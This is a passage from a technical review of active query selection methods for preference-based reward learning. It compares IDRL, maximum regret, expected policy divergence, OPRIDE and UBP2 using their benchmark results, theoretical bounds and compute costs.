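These formulas suit numerical ratings, but a preference is only a yes-or-no answer. When Lindner and colleagues use a Gaussian process, they treat that answer as a noisy measurement of the difference in reward.

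For larger tasks, the learner uses a neural reward model with two hidden layers of 64 units and applies a Laplace approximation to the last layer only. It keeps three candidate policies and continues training them as the reward model changes, instead of starting again. To score a query, it calculates what the last-layer Hessian would be after an answer and inverts it to get the remaining variance.

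### Results on small tasks

Lindner and colleagues used a simulated teacher to answer all queries. Their first tests used grids of 100 cells with random walls and two copies each of ten kinds of object. The learner could ask either for the reward of one cell or for a comparison of two cells. Over 30 random grids, when queries were few, IDRL found better policies than random selection or information gain about the reward did. Its estimate of the reward over the whole grid was usually less accurate, as one would expect from a method that ignores irrelevant cells.

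A smaller task shows why looking for the highest reward is not enough. The agent chooses one of two branches and then moves back and forth at random along it. Every state on the first branch gives a reward of 0.8. Rewards on the second reach 0.91 but average 0.62. A learner that searches for the state with the highest reward will direct its queries to the second branch, although the first gives a higher return.

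Driver simulates a car on a three-lane road. The queries compared trajectories from 200 policies, each optimised for a different random reward. IDRL again did best, but only slightly better than information gain about the reward. The reward had only four features and a constant, so there was probably little irrelevant information to avoid.

The largest gains came in the Corridor tasks, where a simulated robot has to move along a corridor of 13 cells and stop at a goal. The robot is a swimmer in one version and four-legged in the other, and the teacher rates short clips of its movement. The table gives the regret after 20 ratings, which is the return lost compared with a policy trained on the true reward. The number of updates is how many times the learner refreshed its candidate policies.

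| Method | Swimmer | Four-legged robot |
|---|---|---|
| Random queries | 11.8 | 15 |
| Information gain about the reward | 13.3 | 17.2 |
| Expected improvement | 12.0 | 17.5 |
| IDRL, 20 updates | 2.4 | 2.2 |
| IDRL, 4 updates | 2.8 | 5 |
| IDRL, 2 updates | 5.1 | 8 |
| IDRL, 1 update | 7.6 | 12 |

Expected improvement favours clips that might earn a higher rating than any so far. This method and information gain about the reward did no better than random queries, because both spread queries along the whole corridor. IDRL began with clips near the start, where its first policies kept the robot, and moved on as the policies improved. The task suits this strategy because knowing the rewards further along doesn't help a robot that can't yet leave the first cells. The queries also returned numerical ratings, which carry more information than preferences.

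### Eight locomotion tasks

The neural version of IDRL learned from preferences on eight MuJoCo control tasks, with five runs per task and 1,400 comparisons of 40-step clips per run. On average across the tasks, its policies improved faster and scored higher than policies trained with random queries or with queries chosen for information gain about the reward.

IDRL's results varied widely between tasks, which the average doesn't show. IDRL was clearly better than the other methods on the hopping robot and about equal to them on the two-legged walker. It did worse than random queries on a few tasks, including HalfCheetah, a two-legged running robot, even though Lindner and colleagues had tuned IDRL's settings on that task.

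Some of IDRL's advantage also came from the clips it could choose from. The other methods drew their queries from the behaviour of the current policy, while IDRL could also use clips from its three candidate policies. Without those extra clips, IDRL usually performed worse, although it performed better on the swimming robot. The researchers suggest that much of the variation may come from which clips are available. If so, a simpler selection method might also benefit from more varied behaviour.

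### Where the computing time goes

On the locomotion tasks, an IDRL run took about 80 hours on one graphics processor, compared with about 20 for the other methods. Lindner and colleagues attribute the difference to the three candidate policies, which require IDRL to train four policies instead of one. This closely matches the roughly fourfold difference in running time, and the Hessian can't have added much because the last layer has only 64 weights.

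In the Corridor tasks, updating the candidate policies accounts for only part of the running time. Runs that updated them after every query took about 40 hours. Updating them only once cut this to about 20 hours for the swimmer and 10 for the four-legged robot, but the other methods needed only two or three. The researchers attribute the remaining difference to the extra inference needed to pick the most informative query.

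If every update takes equally long, each one took about an hour for the swimmer, which leaves about 19 hours for everything else. Inference would take at least 16 of those hours. The true reward is a weighted sum of 39 features, so a model built directly on those features would need only a 39-by-39 covariance matrix. Much of the inference time may therefore be due to the implementation.

IDRL also assumes that acting in the environment takes little effort. On the locomotion tasks, each candidate policy was trained for ten million steps, as many as the main policy. That is feasible in a simulator but not on a real robot. Novoseller and colleagues designed dueling posterior sampling for settings where trying out behaviour takes as much effort as asking about it. Their method compares the behaviour of two sampled policies directly, so it has no pool of queries to score.

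### Maximum regret

Wilde and colleagues had already proposed asking about policies that would be costly to confuse. Their method, maximum regret, starts with a set of plausible rewards and the best policy for each. Every query compares the behaviour of two of these policies. The score of a pair is

$$P(r_i \mid D)\, P(r_j \mid D)\, \big[R(\pi_i, r_j) + R(\pi_j, r_i)\big],$$

where $R(\pi_i, r_j)$ measures how badly the policy for reward $i$ does if reward $j$ is the true one. The pair with the highest score consists of two policies that both have a realistic chance of being right, where choosing the wrong one would be a serious mistake.

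Suppose two rewards each have probability 0.3. Under the first, its own policy earns 10 and the other policy earns 4. Under the second, its own policy earns 8 and the other earns 7. The regrets, measured as differences in return, are 6 and 1, so the pair's score is $0.3 \times 0.3 \times 7 = 0.63$. If both policies earned nearly the same under either reward, the score would be close to zero, however different the reward weights were.

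Wilde and colleagues compared maximum regret with information gain about the weights, as in *Asking Easy Questions*, on three simulated tasks. They ran each test 200 times, with ten questions per run. In Driver, information gain found more accurate weights, but the two methods produced equally good driving in the end. In a version of Driver with more features, maximum regret brought the median error in driving close to zero by the eighth question, while with information gain it was still about 0.05 after ten. In the third task, a mobile robot had to learn which of 18 areas to avoid or prefer. The two methods estimated the weights equally badly, yet maximum regret found the best route in nearly every run after five questions. With information gain, the average error was still about 0.15 after eight.

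Maximum regret also produced questions that were easier to answer, because it compares behaviours with very different outcomes. In Driver, a simulated judge correctly answered 94% of the questions chosen by maximum regret and 84% of those chosen by information gain. With extra features, the figures were 96% and 92%, and in the mobile robot task both were 99%.

The method has to find a good policy for every reward it considers. It can only compare whole trajectories from those policies, so it didn't fit the clip-based queries in the Corridor and locomotion tests. When Lindner and colleagues tried it in Driver, it did worse than Wilde and colleagues had reported. They suspect that differences in the reward model, the environment or the scoring rule explain the gap, but they had no published code to check against.

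### Expected policy divergence

Daniel, Kroemer and colleagues (2015), in *Active Reward Learning with a Novel Acquisition Function*, took a more direct approach, which is to ask the question whose answer would change the policy most. Their learner asks a person to rate its attempts at a task. For each attempt it might ask about, it imagines a rating, updates the reward model and then updates the policy. The score is

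$$\mathbb{E}_y\big[\mathrm{KL}(\pi_{D+(q,y)} \,\|\, \pi_D)\big],$$

where $\pi_D$ is the updated policy without the new rating, $\pi_{D+(q,y)}$ is the updated policy with it, and the KL divergence measures how much the two differ. The learner asks nothing if the highest score falls below a chosen threshold.

The baseline was probability of improvement, which selects for rating the attempt most likely to beat the best one so far. On a simulated five-jointed arm, both methods reached about the same reward, but expected policy divergence needed fewer ratings. Its queries stopped when the policy converged, after about 400 attempts, while the baseline's continued. On a simulated pendulum swing-up, it needed less than half as many ratings as the baseline. A real robot then learned the swing-up in all three trials, with an average of about eight ratings from the researchers themselves.

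The method requires at least one policy update for each candidate query. Lindner and colleagues' grids have nearly 5,000 pairs of cells to compare, so choosing one query would mean solving nearly 5,000 planning problems. They found that the method required too much computation for the Corridor and locomotion tasks. IDRL instead trains a handful of policies and uses them to score every query.

Expected policy divergence did worse than IDRL in the grids, where it was feasible to run. A large change in the policy isn't necessarily an improvement. If two routes have almost equal returns, a slight change in the estimated reward can switch the robot from one to the other, which changes its actions in many cells but barely increases its return.

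### When the two goals diverge

Bajgar, Gould and colleagues (2025), in *PAC Apprenticeship Learning with Bayesian Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, compared the two goals more directly. Their learner picks a state and asks an expert to show what to do there, instead of asking for preferences. One version chooses queries for information about the reward, and the other for information about whether each action of its current policy is correct, nearly correct or wrong, with more weight on states that the policy visits often.

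In a grid of 100 cells where every journey began at one of two places, the policy-directed version had zero regret after 50 queries, and the reward-directed version did clearly worse. In a grid of 64 cells where a journey could begin anywhere, the two did about equally well, as the original argument predicts. Most rewards are irrelevant when there are only two starting points, because a good policy never enters most of the grid, but an agent that can start anywhere needs a good action for every cell.

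Without weighting states by how often the policy visits them, the policy-directed version did no better than the reward-directed one in the first grid. Each test covered only 16 random grids, and demonstrations give more information than preferences, so the size of the difference may not be the same for preference queries.

### Will the reward work somewhere else?

If someone moved a wall so that the food-collecting robot could reach the pear, the two ratings it had asked for would no longer be enough. A learner that had asked about all four foods could plan a new route immediately. Lindner and colleagues acknowledge that IDRL may not be the best way to learn a reward that generalises, because it aims for a good policy in a single environment. This matters because a main reason to learn a reward instead of a policy is to reuse it.

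Wilde and colleagues' results offer a partial answer. They generated 8,000 imperfect estimates of drivers' weights and tested each in five new situations, with the other car starting in a different place. Driving error in the new situations correlated strongly with driving error in the original one (0.92) but only weakly with error in the weights (0.28). With extra features, the correlations were 0.80 and 0.27. A learner that drives well in one situation will therefore probably drive well in similar ones, even if its weights are wrong.

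But neither error predicted performance in the mobile robot task when the robot had to travel between new places. The task's features describe particular areas of the map, so learning one route reveals little about areas that only other routes cross. In Driver, weights that were almost exactly right gave perfect driving in every situation, but learners rarely get that close with few queries. These correlations compare two measures of error, so they don't show which way of choosing queries generalises better.

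Rewards transfer more easily when their features mean the same thing in both settings. In a separate experiment, Daniel and colleagues taught a robot hand to grasp a box, using probability of improvement to choose which grasps a person should rate. The reward depended only on the forces at the fingertips. The hand then learned to grasp a pestle of a similar size using only the ratings from the box.

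A learner can also choose its queries with a different setting in mind. Ellis, Ghosal and colleagues (2024), in *A Generalized Acquisition Function for Preference-based Reward Learning*, let the designer define what it means for two rewards to be equivalent, for example that they rank behaviour in the target setting in the same order. Let $f(w, w')$ measure how well two rewards agree in this sense. The score of a query is

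$$\sum_y \frac{\mathbb{E}_{w,w'}\big[P(y \mid w)\,P(y \mid w')\,f(w,w')\big]}{\mathbb{E}_{w}\big[P(y \mid w)\big]},$$

where $w$ and $w'$ are independent draws from the posterior and $y$ runs over the possible answers. It is the agreement that the learner can expect among the plausible rewards once it has heard the answer.

For example, two rewards might be equally likely, with $f = -1$ if they differ in the target setting and 0 if they don't. A query scores −0.18 if one of its two possible answers has probability 0.9 under one reward and 0.1 under the other. It scores −0.5 if that probability is 0.5 under both, so the learner prefers the first kind of query. If the two rewards are equivalent in the target setting, every query scores 0, so there is no reason to ask any. Unlike maximum regret or IDRL, this method doesn't have to train a policy for each plausible reward.

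Ellis and colleagues tested choosing queries for the target setting, where the reward will be used, on three transfer problems with simulated judges. In one, the learner asked about one model of a robot arm that feeds a patient, but the reward was for a different model. In another, it asked about the quality of comments in a veterinary forum and applied the reward to a philosophy forum. On all three problems, queries chosen for the target setting led to better-aligned rewards than queries chosen by information gain, with improvements of up to 85%. The researchers evaluated the rewards, not policies trained on them.

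The method in *CRED* (2026) chooses the environment as well as the two trajectories to compare, so a query about the pear could use a grid where the robot can reach it.

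## Do critic-based queries beat Hessian-based ones?

IDRL finds questions that matter for the policy by training candidate policies and, for neural reward models, applying a last-layer Laplace approximation. Yang and colleagues' OPRIDE (Offline Preference-based Reinforcement Learning via In-Dataset Exploration) uses critics for the same purpose, asking about the two trajectories whose relative value the critics disagree on most. With ten queries, it produced better policies than IDRL on 21 of 24 Meta-World tasks. But OPRIDE also trains its final policy more cautiously than IDRL did in these tests, which could account for most or all of its lead.

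### How OPRIDE chooses a pair

The learner starts with a dataset of trajectories that have no rewards. For each query it goes through four steps:

1. It trains $M$ reward models on the answers so far, giving each its own random resample of them.
2. It trains a critic for each reward model with implicit Q-learning, using only the recorded data.
3. It picks the two trajectories that the critics disagree about most.
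4. It asks the judge which is better and adds the answer to its labels.

After the last query, the learner labels every step in the dataset with the average of the reward models and trains the final policy.

If $V_i(\tau)$ is the value that critic $i$ gives to trajectory $\tau$, the score of a pair is

$$\left|\big(V_i(\tau_1)-V_j(\tau_1)\big)-\big(V_i(\tau_2)-V_j(\tau_2)\big)\right|.$$

A critic normally estimates the value of a single state, and the formula doesn't specify how to extend this to a whole trajectory. The trajectory's value could come from one state or from the sum of several.

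Suppose two critics value three trajectories as follows.

| Trajectory | Critic 1 | Critic 2 | Critic 1 minus critic 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5 | 1 | 4 |
| B | 4 | 0 | 4 |
| C | 2 | 3 | −1 |

Comparing A with B scores 0. The critics' values differ by 4 points on each trajectory, but both value A one point above B, so the judge's answer would not help decide between the critics. Comparing A with C scores 5, because the first critic values A 3 points above C and the second values C 2 points above A. Adding a constant to all of one critic's values would not change any score, which is useful because preferences don't determine the zero point of the reward.

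With two critics, finding the best pair takes very little computation. The learner subtracts one critic's value from the other's for each trajectory, then pairs the trajectories with the highest and lowest results. For 10,000 trajectories, this takes 10,000 subtractions and avoids comparing all of the roughly 50 million pairs.

The score has a weakness that information gain avoids. It measures how much the critics disagree about the size of the difference between two trajectories, but a single answer mostly reveals which one the judge prefers. If one critic put A ahead of a fourth trajectory by 15 points and the other put it ahead by 10, the pair would also score 5. Both critics would predict the same answer with near certainty, so the judge's answer would probably teach the learner nothing new.

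Yang and colleagues explain why they use values instead of rewards with an example of a choice between four actions. Two actions end the run with an unknown reward between −1 and 1. The other two give a known reward of zero and lead to states with a high return. A learner that looks for uncertain rewards would compare the first two actions, although a good policy would take neither. A critic estimates the return that good behaviour would get from a given state onwards, so critics that give similar values to the high-return states will also give roughly similar values to the state where the choice arises.

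*Information Directed Reward Learning for Reinforcement Learning* describes IDRL as directing its queries at the policy, which is also OPRIDE's aim. The OPRIDE paper nevertheless contrasts the two methods by saying that OPRIDE seeks information about the best policy instead of the reward. The methods do differ in how they represent uncertainty. IDRL also explicitly compares candidate policies, while OPRIDE can pick any trajectory in the dataset, including one that no good policy would produce.

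### What the guarantee covers

Yang and colleagues prove a bound on how far the learned policy's return can fall short of the best policy's. Leaving out constants, the expected shortfall is at most

$$\frac{1}{1-\gamma}\sqrt{\frac{B\,\ell_1}{N}}+\sqrt{\frac{\kappa\, d\,\ell_2}{(1-\gamma)\,K}}.$$

The first term depends on the dataset, which has size $N$. The coefficient $B$ is large if the data covers the best policy's behaviour poorly, and more queries do not reduce this term. The second term depends on the number of queries, $K$, and halving it takes about four times as many queries. In both terms, $\gamma$ is the discount factor. The factors $\ell_1$ and $\ell_2$ are logarithms, so they grow slowly. $\ell_1$ grows with the size of the dataset and the number of value functions and policies under consideration, and $\ell_2$ grows with the number of queries and possible return differences.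 The Eluder dimension, $d$, is roughly the length of the longest series of comparisons in which each answer could still be a surprise after all the earlier ones.

The proof concerns a different algorithm from the one in the experiments.

| | Algorithm in the proof | Algorithm in the experiments |
|---|---|---|
| Plausible rewards | Every return function that fits the answers closely enough | Two reward models |
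| Value estimates | Deliberately pessimistic | Implicit Q-learning |
| What it compares | Policies that could be optimal | Any recorded trajectories |
| Source of the trajectories | New runs of the two chosen policies | The dataset |
| Result | The average of all the chosen policies | One policy, trained with an adjusted discount factor |

A second theorem covers queries drawn entirely from the dataset. Its bound adds a third term that grows with $C$, the largest ratio between how often the best policy visits a state and how often that state appears in the dataset. If the best policy visits a state that is missing from the dataset, the bound is infinite.

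Even where the theorems apply, they don't show that querying by value beats querying by reward. Yang and colleagues argue that the set of optimal value functions often has a much smaller Eluder dimension than the set of reward functions, so there is less to learn. But the $d$ in their bound describes differences in return, not value functions, so the bound doesn't reflect this supposed advantage. The bound is also far too loose to explain success with ten queries. Its constant $\kappa$, which has the same role as in Schlaginhaufen and colleagues' bound, is already about 22,000 if returns can be as high as 5.

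### Scores with ten queries

The main experiments used a simulated teacher, 50-step segments and five random seeds. They compared IDRL with OPRL, which uses ensemble disagreement, and with Preference Transformer, a transformer reward model trained here on random queries. All the methods then trained a policy with implicit Q-learning. The table gives averages recomputed from individual task scores.

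| Tasks | OPRIDE | IDRL | Preference Transformer, random queries | OPRL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Meta-World, main ten | 67.3 | 57.0 | 31.5 | 30.5 |
| Meta-World, all 24 | 61.3 | 52.5 | 35.6 | 32.9 |
| AntMaze, six | 56.9 | 52.9 | 50.4 | 27.2 |

Yang and colleagues report an average of 65.3 for OPRIDE on the main ten tasks, but the scores in their table average two points higher. OPRIDE beat IDRL on all ten. On the wider set, IDRL won three tasks: basketball by 82.7 to 61.4, and box-close and door-unlock by 0.2 points or less. In AntMaze, IDRL won one of the six mazes, by 63.8 to 62.2, and OPRIDE's average lead was only four points.

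OPRL's low scores are weak evidence against ensemble disagreement because seven of its ten labels came from random queries, one to start each of its seven networks. It then chose the other three queries, one per round.

The Meta-World datasets also favour any method that can find the informative trajectories. Each contains 50 trajectories from a competent scripted policy with some added noise, and 950 from a version of that policy that acts at random 80% of the time. A random pair has a 90% chance of containing only the more erratic trajectories, and ten random pairs have a 36% chance of including no competent trajectory. Random queries would waste fewer labels in a dataset of mostly competent behaviour.

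The largest gap in the main table was on the "push" task, where OPRIDE scored 59.1 and IDRL 30.7. But a policy trained with zero rewards scored 57.5 there, so the gap mostly reflects how much IDRL's learned reward harmed the policy. IDRL also scored below the zero-reward policy on "hammer" (33.6 against 38.1) and "disassemble" (7.4 against 9.3), while OPRIDE scored above it on both.

The scores for "push" are not very reliable. In a separate test with different query budgets, OPRIDE scored 50.9 with ten queries instead of 59.1. Behaviour cloning, which imitates the dataset, scored 1.2 in the same test, although implicit Q-learning with zero rewards should be nearly equivalent to it.

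That test also shows that the benefit of extra labels shrinks quickly. Going from 10 to 20 queries raised OPRIDE's score from 50.3 to 75.9 on "hammer" and from 50.9 to 76.8 on "push". Going to 100 queries raised the scores only to 79.9 and 84.0. On "coffee-push", a tenfold increase in queries added less than three points.

How a method uses its labels can matter as much as which labels it collects. Yang and colleagues also tested contrastive preference learning, which trains a policy directly on preferences without a reward model, and LiRE, which combines comparisons into ranked lists. In averages recomputed over the ten main tasks, contrastive preference learning scored 56.6, nearly matching IDRL, and LiRE scored 60.5, beating it.

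### Human judges in Atari

The researchers recruited 15 people with gaming experience, who each compared 50 pairs for each of five Atari games. This gave up to 750 labels per game, far more than a test with ten queries would.

| Game | OPRIDE | IDRL |
|---|---|---|
| Pong | 17.8 | 15.3 |
| Breakout | 256.7 | 153.7 |
| Q*bert | 13,535 | 8,294 |
| Seaquest | 3,478 | 2,941 |
| Asterix | 426.9 | 357.4 |

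OPRIDE had the best score in every game, with large leads in Breakout and Q*bert, but the cause of those leads is less clear. According to Yang and colleagues, OPRIDE selected the queries that people answered. If the other methods learned from those same answers, the experiment compares how methods train on labels, not how they choose queries. If the other methods chose their own queries, the description leaves out who answered them. The result does show that OPRIDE can work with images and real people.

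### The second aid: a lower discount factor

A reward model trained on ten answers will be wrong about much of the dataset, and a policy trained to maximise it will tend to exploit its overestimates. OPRIDE counters this by giving less weight to future rewards where its critics' value estimates differ most. A critic's training target for each step is normally the step's reward plus 0.99 times the value of the next state. In each batch, OPRIDE replaces 0.99 with 0.7 for the 30% of steps whose estimated values vary most between critics.

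Suppose a step has a reward of 1 and leads to a state with a value of 80. The normal target is 80.2. If the critics disagree about the step, the target drops to 57, so the policy will tend to prefer a step of similar value that the critics agree on.

This change is cautious only when values are positive. If the next state's value were −80, the same change would raise the target from −78.2 to −55 and make the disputed step look better. Yang and colleagues assume rewards between 0 and 1, which rules out negative values, but preferences alone would not rule them out.

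A smoother version, in which the discount factor falls gradually as the variance rises, averaged 83.6 on seven tasks, compared with 83.5 for the simple cut-off. The settings of the cut-off mattered more. On four tasks, lowering the discount factor to 0.7 gave an average of 84.7, compared with 76.8 for 0.8 and 78.3 for 0.6. Applying the change to 20% or 40% of the steps instead of 30% lowered the score by six to eight points.

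The main experiments used the values 0.7 and 30%, which performed best of all those tested on each of the four tasks. These tasks also count towards the 24-task average. IDRL ran with its original settings, which its designers had chosen for online learning. Part of OPRIDE's lead may therefore come from tuning.

The researchers also report that lowering the discount factor works better than lowering uncertain rewards, with average scores of 83.5 and 46.6 on the seven tasks. But the scores for lowering rewards are identical to those they list elsewhere for a method with random queries, so this comparison seems to have changed the queries as well. When both methods used random queries, the advantage was much smaller, 58.1 to 46.6.

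### How much of the lead comes from the queries?

Yang and colleagues did not test IDRL with the lower discount factor or OPRIDE entirely without it. The closest available comparison is a version of OPRIDE that lowered the factor to only 0.95 instead of 0.7. The table combines scores from several of their experiments on the same four tasks: bin-picking, button-press-wall, door-close and faucet-close.

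| Queries | Discount factor not lowered, or lowered only to 0.95 | Lowered to 0.7 |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 53.4 | 70.2 |
| Ensemble disagreement | 63.9 | 70.7 |
| OPRIDE | 71.0 | 84.7 |
| IDRL | 73.3 | Not tested |

With the aid nearly switched off, OPRIDE scored 2.3 points lower than IDRL. This difference is too small to favour IDRL, because OPRIDE's scores had standard deviations of 9 or more on three of the four tasks. Lowering the factor to 0.7 added 17 points with random queries and 14 with OPRIDE's. A similar gain would have put IDRL level with or ahead of OPRIDE, although a method that already performs well may gain less.

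The table does show that OPRIDE's queries were useful. With the discount factor lowered to 0.7, they led to scores 14 points higher than random queries did. Over all seven tasks in the ablation study, which removed parts of the method to measure their effects, the difference was 25 points. Choosing queries by ensemble disagreement did no better than choosing them at random on those tasks, averaging 56.8 against 58.1.

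IDRL beat ensemble disagreement on five of the same seven tasks, even though only ensemble disagreement benefited from the discount factor.

| Task | Random, factor lowered | Disagreement, factor lowered | IDRL, factor not lowered | OPRIDE, factor lowered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bin-picking | 71.9 | 78.5 | 84.7 | 93.3 |
| Button-press-wall | 77.2 | 67.4 | 69.0 | 77.7 |
| Door-close | 72.3 | 88.3 | 78.1 | 94.8 |
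| Faucet-close | 59.4 | 48.7 | 61.5 | 73.1 |
| Peg-insert-side | 13.8 | 9.7 | 67.4 | 79.0 |
| Reach | 83.3 | 86.6 | 75.8 | 88.0 |
| Sweep | 28.7 | 18.2 | 73.0 | 78.5 |

The two policy-directed methods did far better than the others on "peg-insert-side" and "sweep". On the remaining five tasks, IDRL and disagreement had nearly identical averages of about 74, although only disagreement used the lower discount factor. These results support directing queries at the policy, by either method, more clearly than they support using critics instead of a Hessian.

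Yang and colleagues tried to isolate the effect of using values instead of rewards by comparing OPRIDE with a version that used differences in reward. Values did better on all seven tasks. However, the scores for the reward version are identical to those in the ensemble-disagreement column above, so the two probably come from the same runs and don't provide independent evidence.

The offline test may also have put IDRL at a disadvantage, because IDRL normally runs its candidate policies in the environment, which a fixed dataset does not allow. The researchers used the official IDRL code but don't explain how they adapted it, so a version designed for offline data might do better or worse.

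### What the runtimes leave out

According to Yang and colleagues, OPRIDE is easier to implement than IDRL because it needs no Laplace approximation or Hessian. They report that OPRIDE took 0.9 to 1.3 hours on one graphics processor, depending on the task and the number of critics, but they give no time for IDRL. Earlier IDRL runs, which took up to 80 hours, are not comparable because they used online training and most of the extra time went to candidate policies, not the Hessian.

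Training OPRIDE's critics takes substantial compute. The learner trains them for 10,000 steps before the first query and 20,000 before the second, increasing by 10,000 each time to reach 100,000 before the tenth. Over ten queries, this adds up to 550,000 steps per critic.

The reported time is defined as the time to train the reward functions and the policy. Taken literally, this excludes the time to train the critics that choose the queries. Offline algorithms often train a final policy for about a million steps, so training two critics for 550,000 steps each could roughly double the total.

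The number of critic steps also grows with the square of the query budget:

$$10{,}000 \times \frac{K(K+1)}{2}.$$

With 20 queries, each critic would need 2.1 million training steps, and with 100 it would need 50.5 million. Using more queries would therefore require asking them in batches, increasing the number of training steps more slowly, or continuing each critic's previous training for only a few extra steps.

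The researchers save computation on the reward models in two ways. The models share a backbone, meaning every layer except the last, and each iteration processes a sample of 1,000 segments instead of all 10,000. If a network has $L$ layers of equal size, the researchers estimate that training $M$ models this way takes

$$1+\frac{M-1}{L}$$

times as much work as training one. With four layers, two models would take 1.25 times the work instead of twice, and ten would take 3.25 times instead of ten times. For two models, both savings together reduce the work by a factor of 16, but a factor of 10 comes from the smaller sample.

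The measured times are consistent with this. Going from two models to ten added 0.1 to 0.3 hours. Yang and colleagues used two in their main experiments and don't report scores for five or ten, so it is unclear whether more models would have improved the queries.

### What two critics can represent

A posterior over rewards can be wide in many directions, but two critics represent only one, the difference between them. If both critics give a manoeuvre the same value, the learner will not ask about it, even if other reward functions that fit the labels would give it very different values. Retraining after each answer may reveal new disagreements, but only one at a time.

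Two samples also give a very noisy estimate of variance. If the plausible values of a trajectory follow a Gaussian distribution, the variance estimated from two independent draws is less than a tenth of the true variance about 25% of the time. With ten draws, this happens less than once in 2,000 times. Because OPRIDE selects the most extreme differences, it may also pick pairs where the two critics differ by chance.

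Research on offline reinforcement learning, which uses critic ensembles mainly to avoid overestimates, suggests that two critics is a small ensemble. *Q-Ensemble for Offline RL* (2022) describes a method that outperformed earlier algorithms on D4RL but needed up to 500 critics on some datasets. A variant called EDAC needed far fewer because it makes the critics more diverse, penalising those whose values change in the same way when the action changes. According to *UNIQ* (2026), this penalty makes the critics' disagreement a more reliable sign that an action is unfamiliar.

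Sharing layers could make critics less diverse. *Why So Pessimistic?* (Ghasemipour, Gu and Nachum, 2022) compared ensembles of separate networks with several approximations that need less computation. The approximations did well on the simpler tasks but failed on harder ones, where separate networks still worked. OPRIDE shares layers between its reward models, and each critic inherits whatever those models have in common.

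Ghasemipour and colleagues also found that training every critic towards the same pessimistic target can turn the intended penalty into a bonus, which raises some estimates. This happened in 221 of 1,000 simulated runs. They recommend giving each critic its own target. To choose queries, OPRIDE similarly uses critics that each learn from a different reward model.

These studies don't show how many critics a learner needs to choose questions. An estimate too crude to judge an action's safety might still rank pairs usefully, as OPRIDE's results with two critics suggest.

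A value estimate depends on what happens after each action as well as on the rewards, so critics can also disagree because the dataset contains too few examples of a situation. Adding critics would not solve this, and neither would a judge's answer, which can correct only the reward. The last-layer Laplace approximation in IDRL represents only uncertainty about the reward, which labels can reduce.

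### Using critics to decide where to explore

An online learner can reduce both kinds of uncertainty because it can collect new experience as well as ask questions. *UBP2* (Nabail, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) uses critics when collecting experience and reward models when asking questions. Its method, Uncertainty-Balanced Preference Planning, trains separate ensembles to predict rewards, the next state, and future return.

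Before each action, the learner imagines 512 sequences of actions, each 7 or 11 steps long depending on the task. It gives each sequence the score

$$\sum_{t=0}^{H-1}\gamma^t\left(\mu^r_t+\lambda_r\sigma^r_t+\lambda_d\sigma^d_t\right)+\gamma^H\left(\mu^q_H+\lambda_q\sigma^q_H\right).$$

$\mu^r$ is the predicted reward and $\mu^q$ the predicted value at the end of the sequence. The $\sigma$ terms measure uncertainty about the reward ($r$), the next state ($d$) and the value ($q$), and the learner adjusts the weights $\lambda$ automatically. The bonuses steer the learner towards behaviour with high predicted returns or high uncertainty. The learner refines the sequences six times, keeping the best 64 each time, then takes the first action of the resulting plan and replans. Once the query budget runs out, it stops planning and follows a learned policy.

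The critics affect the queries indirectly, by influencing which behaviour is available to ask about. The learner chooses among the recorded segments using only the reward ensemble. A pair's score is the average predicted probability that the first segment is preferred, plus the standard deviation of those predictions.

This score can favour questions with obvious answers. If two models predict 0.9 and 0.1 for a pair of segments, they disagree strongly, and the pair scores 0.90. If both predict 0.99, the pair scores 0.99, although an answer would teach the learner almost nothing. Nabail and colleagues intend the first part of the score to favour valuable behaviour, but it only measures how much better one segment looks than the other.

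The method nevertheless worked well on ten Meta-World tasks. The table shows success rates averaged over all of training, so methods that learn sooner score higher.

| Version | Average success (%) |
|---|---|
| Full method | 76.1 |
| No bonus for reward uncertainty | 75.5 |
| No bonus for value uncertainty | 74.3 |
| No bonus for uncertainty about the next state | 69.8 |
| Full planning, without the new query score | 69.3 |
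| No bonuses and no new query score | 62.6 |

Two earlier methods that don't plan with a learned model of the environment averaged 60.8 and 61.6. Removing the critics' bonus lowered the average by only 1.8 points. The entire drop came from one task, "sweep-into", where success fell from 36.4% to 4.0%. Over the other nine tasks, the version without the bonus did slightly better than the full method. The query score, which doesn't use critics, contributed almost seven points.

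The budgets ranged from 500 simulated labels on the easiest tasks to 10,000 on the hardest, or 50 to 1,000 times OPRIDE's. The two methods therefore address different shortages, and their Meta-World scores are not comparable. Nabail and colleagues also prove that their planner's regret grows more slowly than the number of runs, but the proof assumes well-calibrated Gaussian processes instead of the neural ensembles they used.

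In a further test, they reversed the bonuses after training so that the planner avoided uncertain behaviour. Success fell from 77.7% to 30.8% on "drawer-open" and from 86.2% to 51.0% on "coffee-button". They suggest that the uncertainty in their ensembles is a useful guide for exploration but a poor measure of risk. OPRIDE uses critic disagreement both to choose its questions and to decide which value estimates to lower. Lowering those estimates improved its policies, perhaps because an offline learner can't try an uncertain action and learn from the result.

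## Why can the most uncertain comparisons fail to improve the policy?

Asking about the pairs that reward models disagree on most can produce a worse policy than asking about random pairs. Christiano and colleagues found this in 2017, when they tested which parts of their method were useful. Their learner trained three reward models, drew ten times as many candidate pairs as it needed, and kept the pairs whose predicted answers varied most between the models. When they replaced this selection with random choice, using about 700 simulated labels for each robot task and 5,500 for each Atari game, the policies did better on some tasks. The paper presents these results only as learning curves, and its text doesn't name the tasks.

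The simulated judge in these tests always chose the clip with the higher true reward, so mistaken answers can't explain the harm. The uncertainty estimate, which Christiano and colleagues called crude, may have caused it. They thought a learner should ideally choose the query with the highest expected value.

Four years later, Lee and colleagues reported a more favourable result from their B-Pref benchmark. They compared six ways of choosing queries on one task, in which a simulated four-legged robot learns to walk. They trained the robot with PEBBLE, an algorithm three of them had developed, using 1,000 or 2,000 queries and running each version ten times. Choosing pairs by ensemble disagreement or predictive entropy worked better than choosing them at random. Choosing pairs to cover the recorded states as evenly as possible was no better than random and took longer. Two hybrid schemes, which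 shortlisted uncertain pairs and then picked a varied set from them, did worse than uncertainty alone.

In Lee and colleagues' experiments with one walking robot, the simulated teacher declared ties more often for the uncertain pairs when it was allowed to, yet these pairs still led to higher returns. A tie is informative if the reward models had predicted a clear winner. On this task, teachers that declared ties or skipped poor pairs were more useful than a teacher that always named the better clip. Lee and colleagues concluded that the effects of design choices vary with the task, so this result doesn't contradict the earlier warning.

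### Questions about behaviour the policy has outgrown

PEBBLE is an off-policy algorithm, meaning it keeps learning from the stored behaviour of earlier policies. This saves a lot of simulation, but it also fills the pool of candidate queries with behaviour the robot no longer produces. Hu, Li and colleagues (2023) argue in *Query-Policy Misalignment in Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning* that this is why uncertain queries often do little better than random ones.

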